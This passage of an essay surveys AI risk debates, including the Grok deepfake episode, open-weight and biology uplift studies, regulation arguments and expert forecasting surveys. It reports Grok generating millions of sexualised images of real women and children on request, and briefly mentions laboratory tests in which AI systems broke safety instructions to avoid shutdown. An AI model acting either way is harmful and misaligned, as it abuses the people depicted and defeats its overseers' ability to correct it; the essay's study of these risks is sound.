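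### Sexual deepfakes and other evidence

Some of the most detailed recent evidence of present harm concerns sexual deepfakes, realistic AI-generated sexual images or videos of real people. The largest known episode involved Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok to undress women and children in real photographs, and the chatbot posted the results publicly. Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a generated picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine.

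Not all of these were sexual. The New York Times, which published Conger and colleagues' article, estimated the share that were, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, made its own estimate. AI Forensics published a separate analysis, *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026).

| Source of estimate | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times | Two AI models sorted 525,000 images, and reviewers checked a selection | At least 41% sexualised women, or 1.8 million images |
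| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Random sample of 20,000 images | About 65% were sexualised, or 3 million images, including some 23,000 of children |
| AI Forensics | Analysis of more than 20,000 images | 53% showed people in minimal clothing; 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger |

The results differ partly because the studies used different definitions. The Center for Countering Digital Hate included men and children, and counted any picture of a person in swimwear. Its estimate for children is based on only 101 sampled images, so it is less precise than the overall total. Even the lowest estimate is very large. For comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for such material, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

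The episode also supports Gebru and colleagues' first assumption. On 8 January X limited image creation to paying users, and the number of images dropped significantly. The following week it barred users from asking Grok's public account for images of real people in revealing clothing. Grok then did not respond to most requests for bikinis, but it still produced leotards, and its separate app and website still let people make sexual images in private. The company could evidently have prevented much of the abuse at the start, and it had still not fixed the whole problem after governments began to investigate.

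Xinhua's *1 in 15 adults experience AI-generated image-based abuse* (2026) describes a survey of more than 7,200 adults in Australia, Britain and the United States, led by Australia's RMIT University. Seven percent said that since they turned 18, someone had made, shared or threatened to release AI-generated intimate images of them without their consent. Almost 87% of these people reported some effect on their lives, such as their health, relationships or work. At least 1.2 million children in 11 countries said that someone had turned their pictures into sexual deepfakes in the past year, according to UNICEF's *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’*.

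In the RMIT survey, 10.2% of the men reported abuse, compared with 3.8% of the women, though the women reported worse effects. Politicians show the opposite pattern. For *Who Gets Deepfaked?* (2026), Shultz checked 5,872 members of national parliaments in the European Union and found 138 women and nine men who appeared in deepfake pornography or had some association with it. That is one in 14 of the women and one in 500 of the men. Both results can be right, because a survey includes private threats but misses victims who never learn about the images, while an audit of websites finds only public material and mostly covers famous people.

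"Association" is a broad term here. For *Targeted and Ignored*, a later audit of the European Parliament, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members and found 50 members, 46 of them women. Only eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated sexual images that were still online. Another 22 had pages that combined their portrait or biography with a link to an app for making such images. Those pages make abuse easy but don't prove that anyone has made an image.

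Shultz found that politicians in countries with deepfake laws were no less exposed than those elsewhere, which is the study's most awkward result for supporters of acting now. Shultz blames poor enforcement, which is plausible because many of the laws only take effect after a victim finds an image and complains, and many of the websites are small and offshore. But a comparison between countries cannot show whether better enforcement would be enough. Shultz and colleagues want regulators to act without waiting for complaints, and want search engines, app stores, payment companies and web hosts to have a duty to help prevent the abuse. They also want strict enforcement of the European Union's ban on "nudification" apps.

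Other harms are harder to measure. Gebru and colleagues gave no figures for data workers with post-traumatic stress. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future*, a medium-sized data centre uses an estimated 360,000 gallons of water a day for cooling, but nobody outside the industry can be sure of AI's full environmental impact because companies do not publish the data. This lack of data is an argument for compulsory disclosure, even if the harm turns out to be small.

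### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Many in the ethics camp believe that warnings about extinction actively make present harms worse. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe the result as "deferred justice", since people whom AI already harms have to wait until someone has dealt with a speculative danger. The distraction argument runs roughly as follows:

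1. Public attention, research money and legislators' time are limited.
2. Talk of extinction draws investment into AI, gives company heads a leading role in policy debates, and turns the attention of companies and legislators to future systems.
3. This leaves less attention and money for the harms that AI causes now.
4. Talk of extinction therefore distracts from present harms.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) analysed a similar version of this argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* and found little support for it. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022 to 2023, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply than fear of extinction does. Executives are prominent in policy debates in many industries, and those in tobacco and energy usually played risks down. Legislators also continued to address present harms. In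 2024 California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

Swoboda and colleagues concede that there may be some distraction. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, a main target of the distraction argument, but their reasoning is easy to check. Its weakness is that it mostly shows that attention to present harms survived, and cannot show how much more they would have received if nobody had talked about extinction.

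In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three experiments on public opinion that they ran in 2024. The samples were 3,000 Americans, 3,000 people split equally between Britain and the United States, and 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines and short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Depending on the study, everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, or how much they would matter.

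As intended, the headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which participants in every group of the third study considered more likely than catastrophe. One result fit the distraction argument. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. In the larger third study, such readers rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been chance.

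The essay *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, on the forum LessWrong, concludes from these experiments that the claim of distraction "simply is not true", which goes further than the evidence. Hoes and Gilardi tested what members of the public think after reading a few headlines. A foundation with a fixed budget, or a senator with time for one AI bill, may still have to choose between addressing present harms and future risks.

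There is less evidence about money and researchers. Roytburg and Miller collected 6,442 papers on AI safety or ethics from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They classed 2,959 as purely about ethics and 2,874 as purely about safety, so safety research had not pushed ethics research out of these conferences. But two of the conferences specialise in ethics, and the count leaves out companies' unpublished work and budgets.

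The safety camp may have a practical reason to talk about present harms too. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rose when the messages dealt with nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. They argue that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long.

### *Nature*'s editorial and Price's reply

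The journal *Nature* took up the distraction argument in June 2023, in an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors thought that visions of an all-powerful machine encouraged investment, weakened the case for regulation and fuelled a race between nations. They also complained that a narrow group of executives and technologists was dominating the discussion. They called stories about existential risk "fearmongering" and asked for serious discussion of "actual risks".

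The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, replied twice. Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, called it absurd to assume that people could not worry about two things at once. Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, developed the risk-management principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

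Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that rubber seals could fail in the cold, and managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the real risk at about one in 100. For a technology that could kill everyone, Price suggests the safety of commercial aviation as a very rough minimum standard. That is around one accident per 10 million flights, based on about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year.

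Someone who wants people to take the danger seriously therefore only has to show that it isn't negligible, while someone who wants to dismiss it has to be almost certain that it is. Price says *Nature*'s editors could not have had the expertise to be that certain, particularly when leading AI scientists disagreed with them.

One objection is that the principle would let anyone block anything by imagining a big enough disaster. Price agrees that this is reasonable in general, but answers that experts' probabilities for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Nobody can measure those probabilities the way an airline measures accidents, but that was largely true of the shuttle too.

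Price argues convincingly against the editors' dismissal of the risk. The argument is much less useful for deciding what governments should do, because a risk can deserve study without justifying every measure against it. It also does not rebut the complaint that executives dominate the debate, and that complaint would be fair even if the danger were real.

### Shared rules and conflicting demands

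The same rules may sometimes help with both present and future harms. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023), Brauner and Chan argued that work on AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. As examples of cooperation, Bristow and colleagues mention open letters in favour of restricting non-consensual deepfakes, covering general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act, and legally protecting independent researchers who test AI systems.

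Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,775 papers on AI ethics with 1,780 on AI safety. Papers in both fields raised concerns about weak governance, secrecy about data, and tests that do not measure what they are meant to. An AI model sorted the papers, with human checks on 272 of them, and classified about 95% as not engaging seriously with the other field. Only 59 papers properly combined the two sets of concerns.

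The table sets out how some common demands might serve both camps, and where they could still disagree.

| Demand | Use against present harms | Use against catastrophe | Possible conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Finding discriminatory output | Finding dangerous abilities | Which tests come first |
| Disclosure of data and design | Showing whose work a company used | Helping outsiders spot risks | Details may help others copy a dangerous model |
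| Liability for developers | Compensating victims | Making companies more careful | Compensation is useless after an extinction |
| Licences for frontier models | Keeping harmful products off the market | Stopping a dangerous release | Licences may protect large firms from competition |

Technical safeguards can also conflict. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite research in which methods for reducing a model's toxic output made its predictions more biased against marginalised groups. They also cite a mathematical proof that making a system both resistant to tampering and protective of private data is harder than doing either alone. A regulator who requires one safeguard without checking how it affects the other may only move the harm to different people.

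The sharpest conflict is over open weights, where safety researchers worry mainly about misuse and ethics researchers about who controls AI and who can afford it. Better evidence about misuse would help, but it would not settle how much power the largest companies should have. Some trade-offs in funding are equally hard to avoid. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing biased and toxic material from training data, which could help people who face discrimination today but might do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

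## The case against new restrictions

People who opposed new AI rules after 2023 often disagreed with each other about the technology. Some expected AI to transform the world and wanted that to happen sooner. Others mainly wanted anyone to be able to download and study powerful models. A third group thought AI would spread slowly enough for existing institutions to cope. These views depend on different assumptions, so evidence against one may not weaken the others.

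### Andreessen and the cost of delay

The best-known accelerationist is Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI companies. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, published a week after the extinction statement, Andreessen (2023) called the fear of AI a moral panic. He expected AI to give every child a tutor and every scientist a collaborator, and to raise productivity and wages. He dismissed the fear of extinction as a "category error", arguing that evolution gave animals a drive to survive, whereas AI is code that people own and control. He also complained that people who predicted extinction offered no testable hypothesis and could not say how anyone would know the danger was near.

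He accepted that AI would help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments. He proposed enforcing existing laws, banning any new misuse as it appeared, and using AI for defence. He said he knew of no proposed misuse that was not already illegal. That claim was too confident even in 2023, when many places had no law against making sexual deepfakes of adults. Existing laws are also little comfort in a biological attack, where prosecution comes too late and the outcome depends on the defences.

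In October 2023, Andreessen (2023) wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and he called deaths that a blocked AI would have prevented "a form of murder". He named the precautionary principle as an enemy and blamed it for holding back nuclear power. He also cited an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of its value. If that holds for AI, the public loses about 49 times as much as the company when a rule blocks a useful product, so the company's own complaints will understate the loss.

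The manifesto recommends two pseudonymous leaders of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement that began in 2022 and whose name is a play on effective altruism. 404 Media's *Marc Andreesen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* noted that Andreessen had "e/acc" in his Twitter handle. Followers of the movement generally consider the risk of extinction negligible, and think competition among many AIs would control it better than a government could. Some of them also want civilisation to use ever more energy and spread through the universe, but the case against new restrictions does not depend on that goal. According to Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023), Andreessen also had influence with Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and was due to speak at Schumer's next forum on AI.

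Whether delay costs more lives than it saves depends on the size of the danger. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI will save a million lives a year through better medicine, and that a rule postpones this by one year. About eight billion people are alive, so the rule still saves more lives than it costs, on average, if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than

1 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.0125%.

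Andreessen can reject every delay because he puts the danger at roughly zero, but people who think it is much larger can accept a delay. The claim that delay causes deaths barely counts against a duty to report test results, because reporting need not delay a medicine.

Andreessen gives weak reasons for thinking the danger is tiny. The writer Alan Jacobs, in notes on the June essay, observed that Andreessen promised an infinitely compassionate AI and later insisted that AI was just code that wanted nothing. A program does not have to be alive to pursue an objective that its developer did not intend. Andreessen asked what would count as evidence of the danger, and the United Nations panel has since described laboratory tests in which AI systems violated safety instructions to avoid a shutdown. An accelerationist can reply that researchers designed those tests to provoke such behaviour. That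 reply would no longer work if the behaviour appeared in ordinary use and persisted after developers tried to remove it.

### The China argument

Andreessen thought the greatest risk of all was that China would win the race to dominate AI. Opponents of regulation have used this argument ever since, usually in the following form:

1. The country that leads in AI will gain a large economic and military advantage.
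2. China's government would use that advantage for authoritarian control, at home and abroad.
3. New rules would slow American companies more than Chinese ones.
4. The United States should therefore avoid new rules.

The argument depends mostly on its third premise, which is true of some rules and false of others. A halt that bound only American companies would clearly help their Chinese rivals, but a requirement to publish a safety plan would be a very small burden on a frontier developer. Chinese developers also face rules, since China has regulated public generative AI services since August 2023. Not all of them ignore the danger, either. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), by Tse, Galeev and colleagues, including staff of the Chinese developer Z.AI, recommends more cautious warning levels for open models than for closed ones.

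Andreessen's opposition to regulatory barriers for open-source AI is also in tension with his concern about China. Anyone in China can download an American model once its developer has published it, so a person who feared China above all would have some reason to restrict publication. This mattered more in 2023 than it does now, because Chinese companies have since published very capable models of their own. In November 2026 the American company Reflection AI released its first open-weight model, Beam. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) presents Beam as an advance for Western open models and compares it with China's GLM-5.2 and Qwen 3.8-Max. American limits on open weights would leave the Chinese models available to everyone.

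Competition with China is not a reason to oppose a particular rule if the rule does not slow American developers, or if China accepts an equivalent one that outsiders can verify. Andreessen had other objections, so neither condition would persuade him.

### Open weights and the Mozilla letter

Meta's Yann LeCun was more worried that a few American companies would control AI. In October 2023 he publicly accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for rules that would give them that control. He wanted governments to regulate products but not research. At the end of that month he signed the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which Mozilla published the day before the first international AI safety summit began in Britain.

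The signatories, eventually 1,821 of them, came from several camps. They included Joy Buolamwini, known for work on discrimination by facial recognition software, Bruce Schneier, Arvind Narayanan and someone from Andreessen's firm. Founders of Mistral and Hugging Face, whose businesses depend on open models, also signed. The signatories conceded that people could misuse open models, but said the same was true of closed ones and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. They called the idea that only tight control can protect society "naive at best, dangerous at worst".

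In March 2024, Mozilla (2024) and the Center for Democracy and Technology asked the White House and Congress to "exercise great caution" over rules on publishing open models. They were arguing against one kind of rule, so their request was much narrower than Andreessen's. Mozilla Foundation's *Sign the Petition* asks for enforceable regulation of safety, privacy and fairness, and rejects self-regulation.

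The argument from scrutiny is based on open-source software, where outsiders find flaws and the maintainers fix them. It applies only partly to AI. Researchers need access to a model's weights for some safety work, and people can run an open model without sending private data to a company. But as Tse and colleagues point out, a fix helps only if the people running the model choose to install it. And if a model gives out too much information about pathogens, anyone exploiting that will keep the old copy.

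### The marginal-risk test

Supporters of open weights often ask critics to show marginal risk, the danger that a model adds beyond what people could already do without it. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues turned this into a procedure in a 2024 paper, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Applied to biological weapons, it runs as follows:

1. Specify the threat. Who would use the model, and for what? One case is a novice who wants to produce a virus.
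2. Estimate the existing risk, meaning how far that person could get with textbooks, search engines and other tools.
3. Take account of existing defences, such as DNA suppliers that screen their orders.
4. Gather evidence of what the model adds, ideally by comparing people who have it with people who do not.
5. Consider how easily society could strengthen its defences against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and the remaining uncertainty.

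Kapoor and colleagues found that research at the time could not establish the marginal risk of open models for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still calls it unclear how much risk these models add compared with closed ones.

The result depends heavily on the baseline in the second step. Reflection AI compared Beam with other open models, including a dozen in its biology tests. It rated Beam's effect as "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, meaning that Beam does not materially expand the threat relative to comparable open models. This comparison is reasonable for a single release, since withholding Beam would achieve little if an attacker could download an equally capable rival, but it is a poor guide to a series of releases. Suppose each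 new open model raises an attacker's chance of success by 15% over the previous one (an invented figure). Every developer can call its own contribution small, yet after ten releases the chance has roughly quadrupled (1.15¹⁰ ≈ 4). Developers would see the increase only if they also compared each model with a fixed baseline, such as an attacker with no AI.

Open release is also irreversible, whereas a company can open a closed model later, so Tse and colleagues want more caution before release. But they say the largest open models need so much computing power and expertise to run and alter that the risk of deliberate misuse comes mainly from well-resourced attackers. They also left loss of control out of their list of risks because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse.

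### Trials with novices in biology

The fourth step has been easiest to carry out in biology, where researchers measure "uplift", or how much more AI helps people than the resources they would otherwise use. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists several of these studies, including the following.

| Year | Participants and task | Result |
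|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 15 teams playing attackers, with AI and the web or the web alone | No significant uplift |
| 2024 | 30 experts in an Anthropic trial with Claude 3 | No significant uplift |
| 2025 | 8 people in an Anthropic laboratory trial | No evidence of uplift |
| 2025 | 10 people in a pilot laboratory trial | Trend in favour of AI, but too few people |
| 2025 | Anthropic trial with Claude Opus 4 | Uplift of 2.53 times |
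| 2026 | 57 novices working on computers | 4.16 times as accurate with AI |
| 2026 | 153 novices in a laboratory | No significant uplift in the main outcome |

The last, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), is by far the largest laboratory trial. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked on five tasks that model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. They had safety training but no protocols, and had to choose the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Assessors did not know who had used AI.

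The main outcome was completion of three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four participants with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). AI users succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% versus 55.3%), though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. They also did better at 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a reduction of about a quarter to more than a doubling.

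So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that AI made no difference. The low success rate is much better evidence that the chatbots of mid-2025 could not turn most novices into competent virologists in eight weeks. Experts and forecasters in a companion survey had expected completion rates of 27% with AI and 12% without.

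The trial also bears on the dispute over open weights, although it tested only closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. The models ran without their usual safety classifiers, so they are a fair stand-in for an open model whose safeguards somebody has removed. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) put open models less than a year behind the leading closed ones, so open models had probably reached the level of those in the trial by mid-2026. The result is somewhat reassuring about those open models, but it is very weak evidence about the models of late 2026, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst case.

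Models of the same generation helped novices far more on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people up to 13 hours to work on problems from eight sets of biology tests. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

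The most likely explanation for the contrast is that AI supplied knowledge but not manual skill. Participants in the laboratory trial, with or without AI, named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Lack of manual skill may not remain a barrier. *ABC-Bench* (2026) describes a test in which an OpenAI model wrote and ran a procedure that assembled DNA on a laboratory robot. People with some training may also be a greater concern than novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university biology could gain more from AI, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

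Anyone who defends open weights by the marginal-risk test should change position if a larger trial with current models showed a big improvement in the laboratory that better screening of DNA orders could not offset. A clear null result should equally reassure people who want to restrict these models.

### AI as normal technology

Kapoor and Narayanan, who worked on the marginal-risk paper, made a broader case in *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025). They distinguish between improving AI methods, developing useful products, and getting those products adopted. Methods may improve quickly, but a hospital needs years to test a product, retrain its staff and reorganise its work. Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity because they had to change their layout and management. If AI spreads at a similar pace, governments will have time to notice harms and respond.

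Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that restricting access to powerful AI, which they call nonproliferation, would leave society more fragile. They expect such restrictions to fail eventually because training gets cheaper every year. Until then, a few companies would supply everyone, and a flaw in one company's model would affect all its users at once. When the restrictions failed, defenders would have little experience with the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead place defences closer to the harm. A request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster, but an email filter can check the sender and the links.

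That approach allows for plenty of regulation, including mandatory incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Its weak point is the assumption that openness brings variety. Tse and colleagues warn that a large share of applications can also come to depend on a handful of open models and share their flaws, with no central company able to install a fix.

Since April 2025, the evidence that AI diffuses slowly has been mixed. Chatbots gained users far faster than the internet did, but Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued that light use by many people is different from a change in how they work. The Danish figures on jobs and wages still fit that view, as does the laboratory trial, in which people who used AI more did not do better at growing cells.

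AI agents are a bigger problem for the argument from slow diffusion. AI now does long stretches of software work and research with little supervision. *ABC-Bench* reports that leading models match or exceed experts on tasks that combine biology and programming. Diffusion is slow partly because people have to learn to use a tool well, but in the study by Zhang and colleagues, models often did better alone than novices did using them. An organisation that lets agents work alone avoids some of that delay.

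Misuse can also spread faster than legitimate use, because a criminal does not need a regulator's approval or a retrained workforce. Grok's sexualised images spread within days, before xAI or any government had effective defences. AI's slow spread through most workplaces so far is therefore a poor reason to expect a long warning before every kind of harm. Narayanan and Kapoor would have to revise their view if agents quickly took over work in fields such as medicine or finance without close human oversight, or if an attack caused great damage despite well-funded defences.

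### Regulatory capture

Andreessen, LeCun and the signatories of Mozilla's letter all feared that regulation would protect the largest AI companies from competition. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry bends rules or regulators to its own benefit. Andreessen compared this to the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s, which devout Baptists supported and which benefited bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally. In his view, the Baptists of AI are people who sincerely fear extinction, and the bootleggers are company heads who want a government-approved cartel. He thought the bootleggers usually win, and pointed out that the largest American banks grew after the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, a law meant to rein them in.

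Many compliance costs are much the same for a large company and a small one, so they weigh more heavily on the small one. A $2 million audit would take 0.02% of revenue at a company with revenue of $10 billion, but 20% at one with revenue of $10 million. Altman gave critics a good example in May 2023, when he told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most powerful models. His company, OpenAI, would have been well placed to get a licence.

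But the same companies also lobbied against rules. TIME reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to weaken its AI Act, and OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed California's safety bill in 2024. This would be hard to explain if safety rules mainly benefited the market leaders. A company may, however, support a licence that burdens its rivals and oppose a liability rule that burdens itself, both out of self-interest. Capture can therefore produce too little regulation as well as too much. Andreessen also wrote that anyone paid to spread alarm about AI was probably a bootlegger, but as an investor in AI companies, he has at least as much money at stake in the opposite conclusion.

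The charge that a rule favors incumbents is best judged rule by rule, by looking at who asked for the measure, who pays for it and whether small developers are exempt. Someone who opposes a rule on these grounds should reconsider if it costs the leading companies more than their challengers, and if new companies keep entering the market after it takes effect. A new law that covers only models above a high compute threshold easily meets the first condition. It could still become a barrier later if computing gets cheaper, small companies begin to cross the threshold, and legislators fail to raise it.

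## Studies of why experts disagree about the risk

Yudkowsky expects advanced AI to kill everyone, while Andreessen puts the danger at roughly zero. Since 2023, several research teams have studied why such views differ. People may believe different things about AI, care about different things, or accept different kinds of evidence. The distinction matters because research can correct false beliefs but cannot determine how much people should value future generations.

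### The AI Impacts survey

In autumn 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. About 15% of those they contacted took part. Their combined answers implied a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. In a similar survey a year earlier, the date was 2060.

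The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Some participants, picked at random, instead estimated the chance that this would happen because people could not control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. The second figure should be no higher than the first, since losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. The wording also changed the forecasts of AI's abilities. The forecast date for full automation was 2047 when the question was about tasks and 2116 when it was about occupations, although an occupation is largely a collection of tasks.

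The survey is therefore a poor source for exact probabilities, and it is now three years old. It is better evidence that concern was common among AI researchers. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. But the response rate was 15%, so the share among all researchers could be quite different. Explaining why experts disagree required studying fewer people in more depth.

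### Eight weeks of structured argument

In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute saw AI specialists and skilled general forecasters disagree sharply about the risk of extinction. In April and May 2023 it ran an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to identify the source of their disagreement. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how 11 "concerned" and 11 "sceptical" participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing online and in video calls.

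Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters. Most superforecasters earned that title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a forecasting tournament funded by a US intelligence agency, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The other two sceptics were specialists in the field, as were all the concerned participants. Recommendations for the concerned group came from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, and from others in effective altruism, a movement that has long worked on extinction risks. The project therefore compared two groups that already disagreed, and its medians do not represent experts in general.

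The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute defined this as extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below a trillion dollars a year for at least a million years.

| Median forecast | Concerned group | Sceptical group |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
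| The same, after eight weeks | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI that surpasses human thinking in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Extinction, loss of half the population or very low wellbeing because of AI, within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

The final medians for catastrophe fall on opposite sides of the 0.2% break-even chance in the earlier invented example, so people who hold them could vote opposite ways on the same law. Even the concerned group's small shift had little to do with the sceptics' arguments. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4.

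Misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the gap. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31, and each group could summarise the other's case well. The groups agreed about whether very capable AI would arrive this century, but differed over how soon AI would far exceed people at everything, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill every human, and how well society would respond.

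These disagreements stemmed from different starting points. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while concerned participants started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. The concerned participants were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with many steps, which the sceptics thought were a bad way to predict the future.

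### The questions that would change minds

Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions with an answer by about 2030 that would change their forecasts for 2100. For each one, they estimated how likely the event was and what they would then think about the risk if it did or did not happen. A person's present forecast has to equal the average of the two later ones, weighted by their probabilities. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a concerned person who puts the risk at 25% and sees a 20% chance of some reassuring event. If it happened, the person's forecast would fall to 6.2%, and if it did not, the forecast would rise to 29.7%:

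0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

In this example, the less likely answer would change the person's mind more. For at least half of each group, the best available question was about as informative as the one in this example.

One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find before 2030 that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down without human help. Such a finding would make the sceptics more worried, because they wanted practical demonstrations, while its absence would make the concerned group less worried, because AI would have gone years without showing these abilities. Yet learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The laboratory tests in which models disobeyed instructions in order to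 avoid being shut down do not settle the question, because a model would also have to copy itself and acquire resources.

Most other cruxes mattered mainly to one side. The concerned group gave the highest rank to questions about alignment (making AI do what people want) and progress in alignment research, while the sceptics gave it to questions about lethal technologies and harmful power-seeking by AI. Participants also expected to learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds. That could be reasonable, since a trusted colleague may have seen new evidence, but it could also keep members of each group agreeing with each other.

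The economic effects of AI over the next few years, and progress in many of its abilities, were weak cruxes. This may explain why impressive new models have not settled the disagreement about extinction risk. A sceptic who already expected AI to surpass people by 2100 has little reason to change position when models get better at mathematics.

Forecasters who give very different probabilities can also favour similar policies. Many of the sceptics considered their own forecasts worryingly high. One wrote that governments should respond in the same way to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying as to a 25% chance, since both were "too damn high". Like Price's argument, this does not justify any particular measure.

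### Are sceptics unfamiliar with safety research?

People in the safety camp often complain that AI researchers who are sceptical of the risk have never studied the arguments for it. Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, mostly academics, for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* "P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe.

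Field found two clusters of belief. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool, without goals of its own, that people could always switch off. Others expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control. Most respondents did not know AI safety terms well. For "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to stay switched on and gain resources, 63% had never heard the term or knew only the name. For "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI that is more capable than its supervisors, 58% had never heard the term or knew only the name.

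People who knew these terms were more worried. Only 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with its premises.

The evidence for that explanation is weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated only weakly (−0.23) with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, so it explains about 5% of the variation in that belief. The cause could also run the other way, because people who worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Only around 10% of those Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers, perhaps ten people in all, came through a fellowship that Field had also attended.

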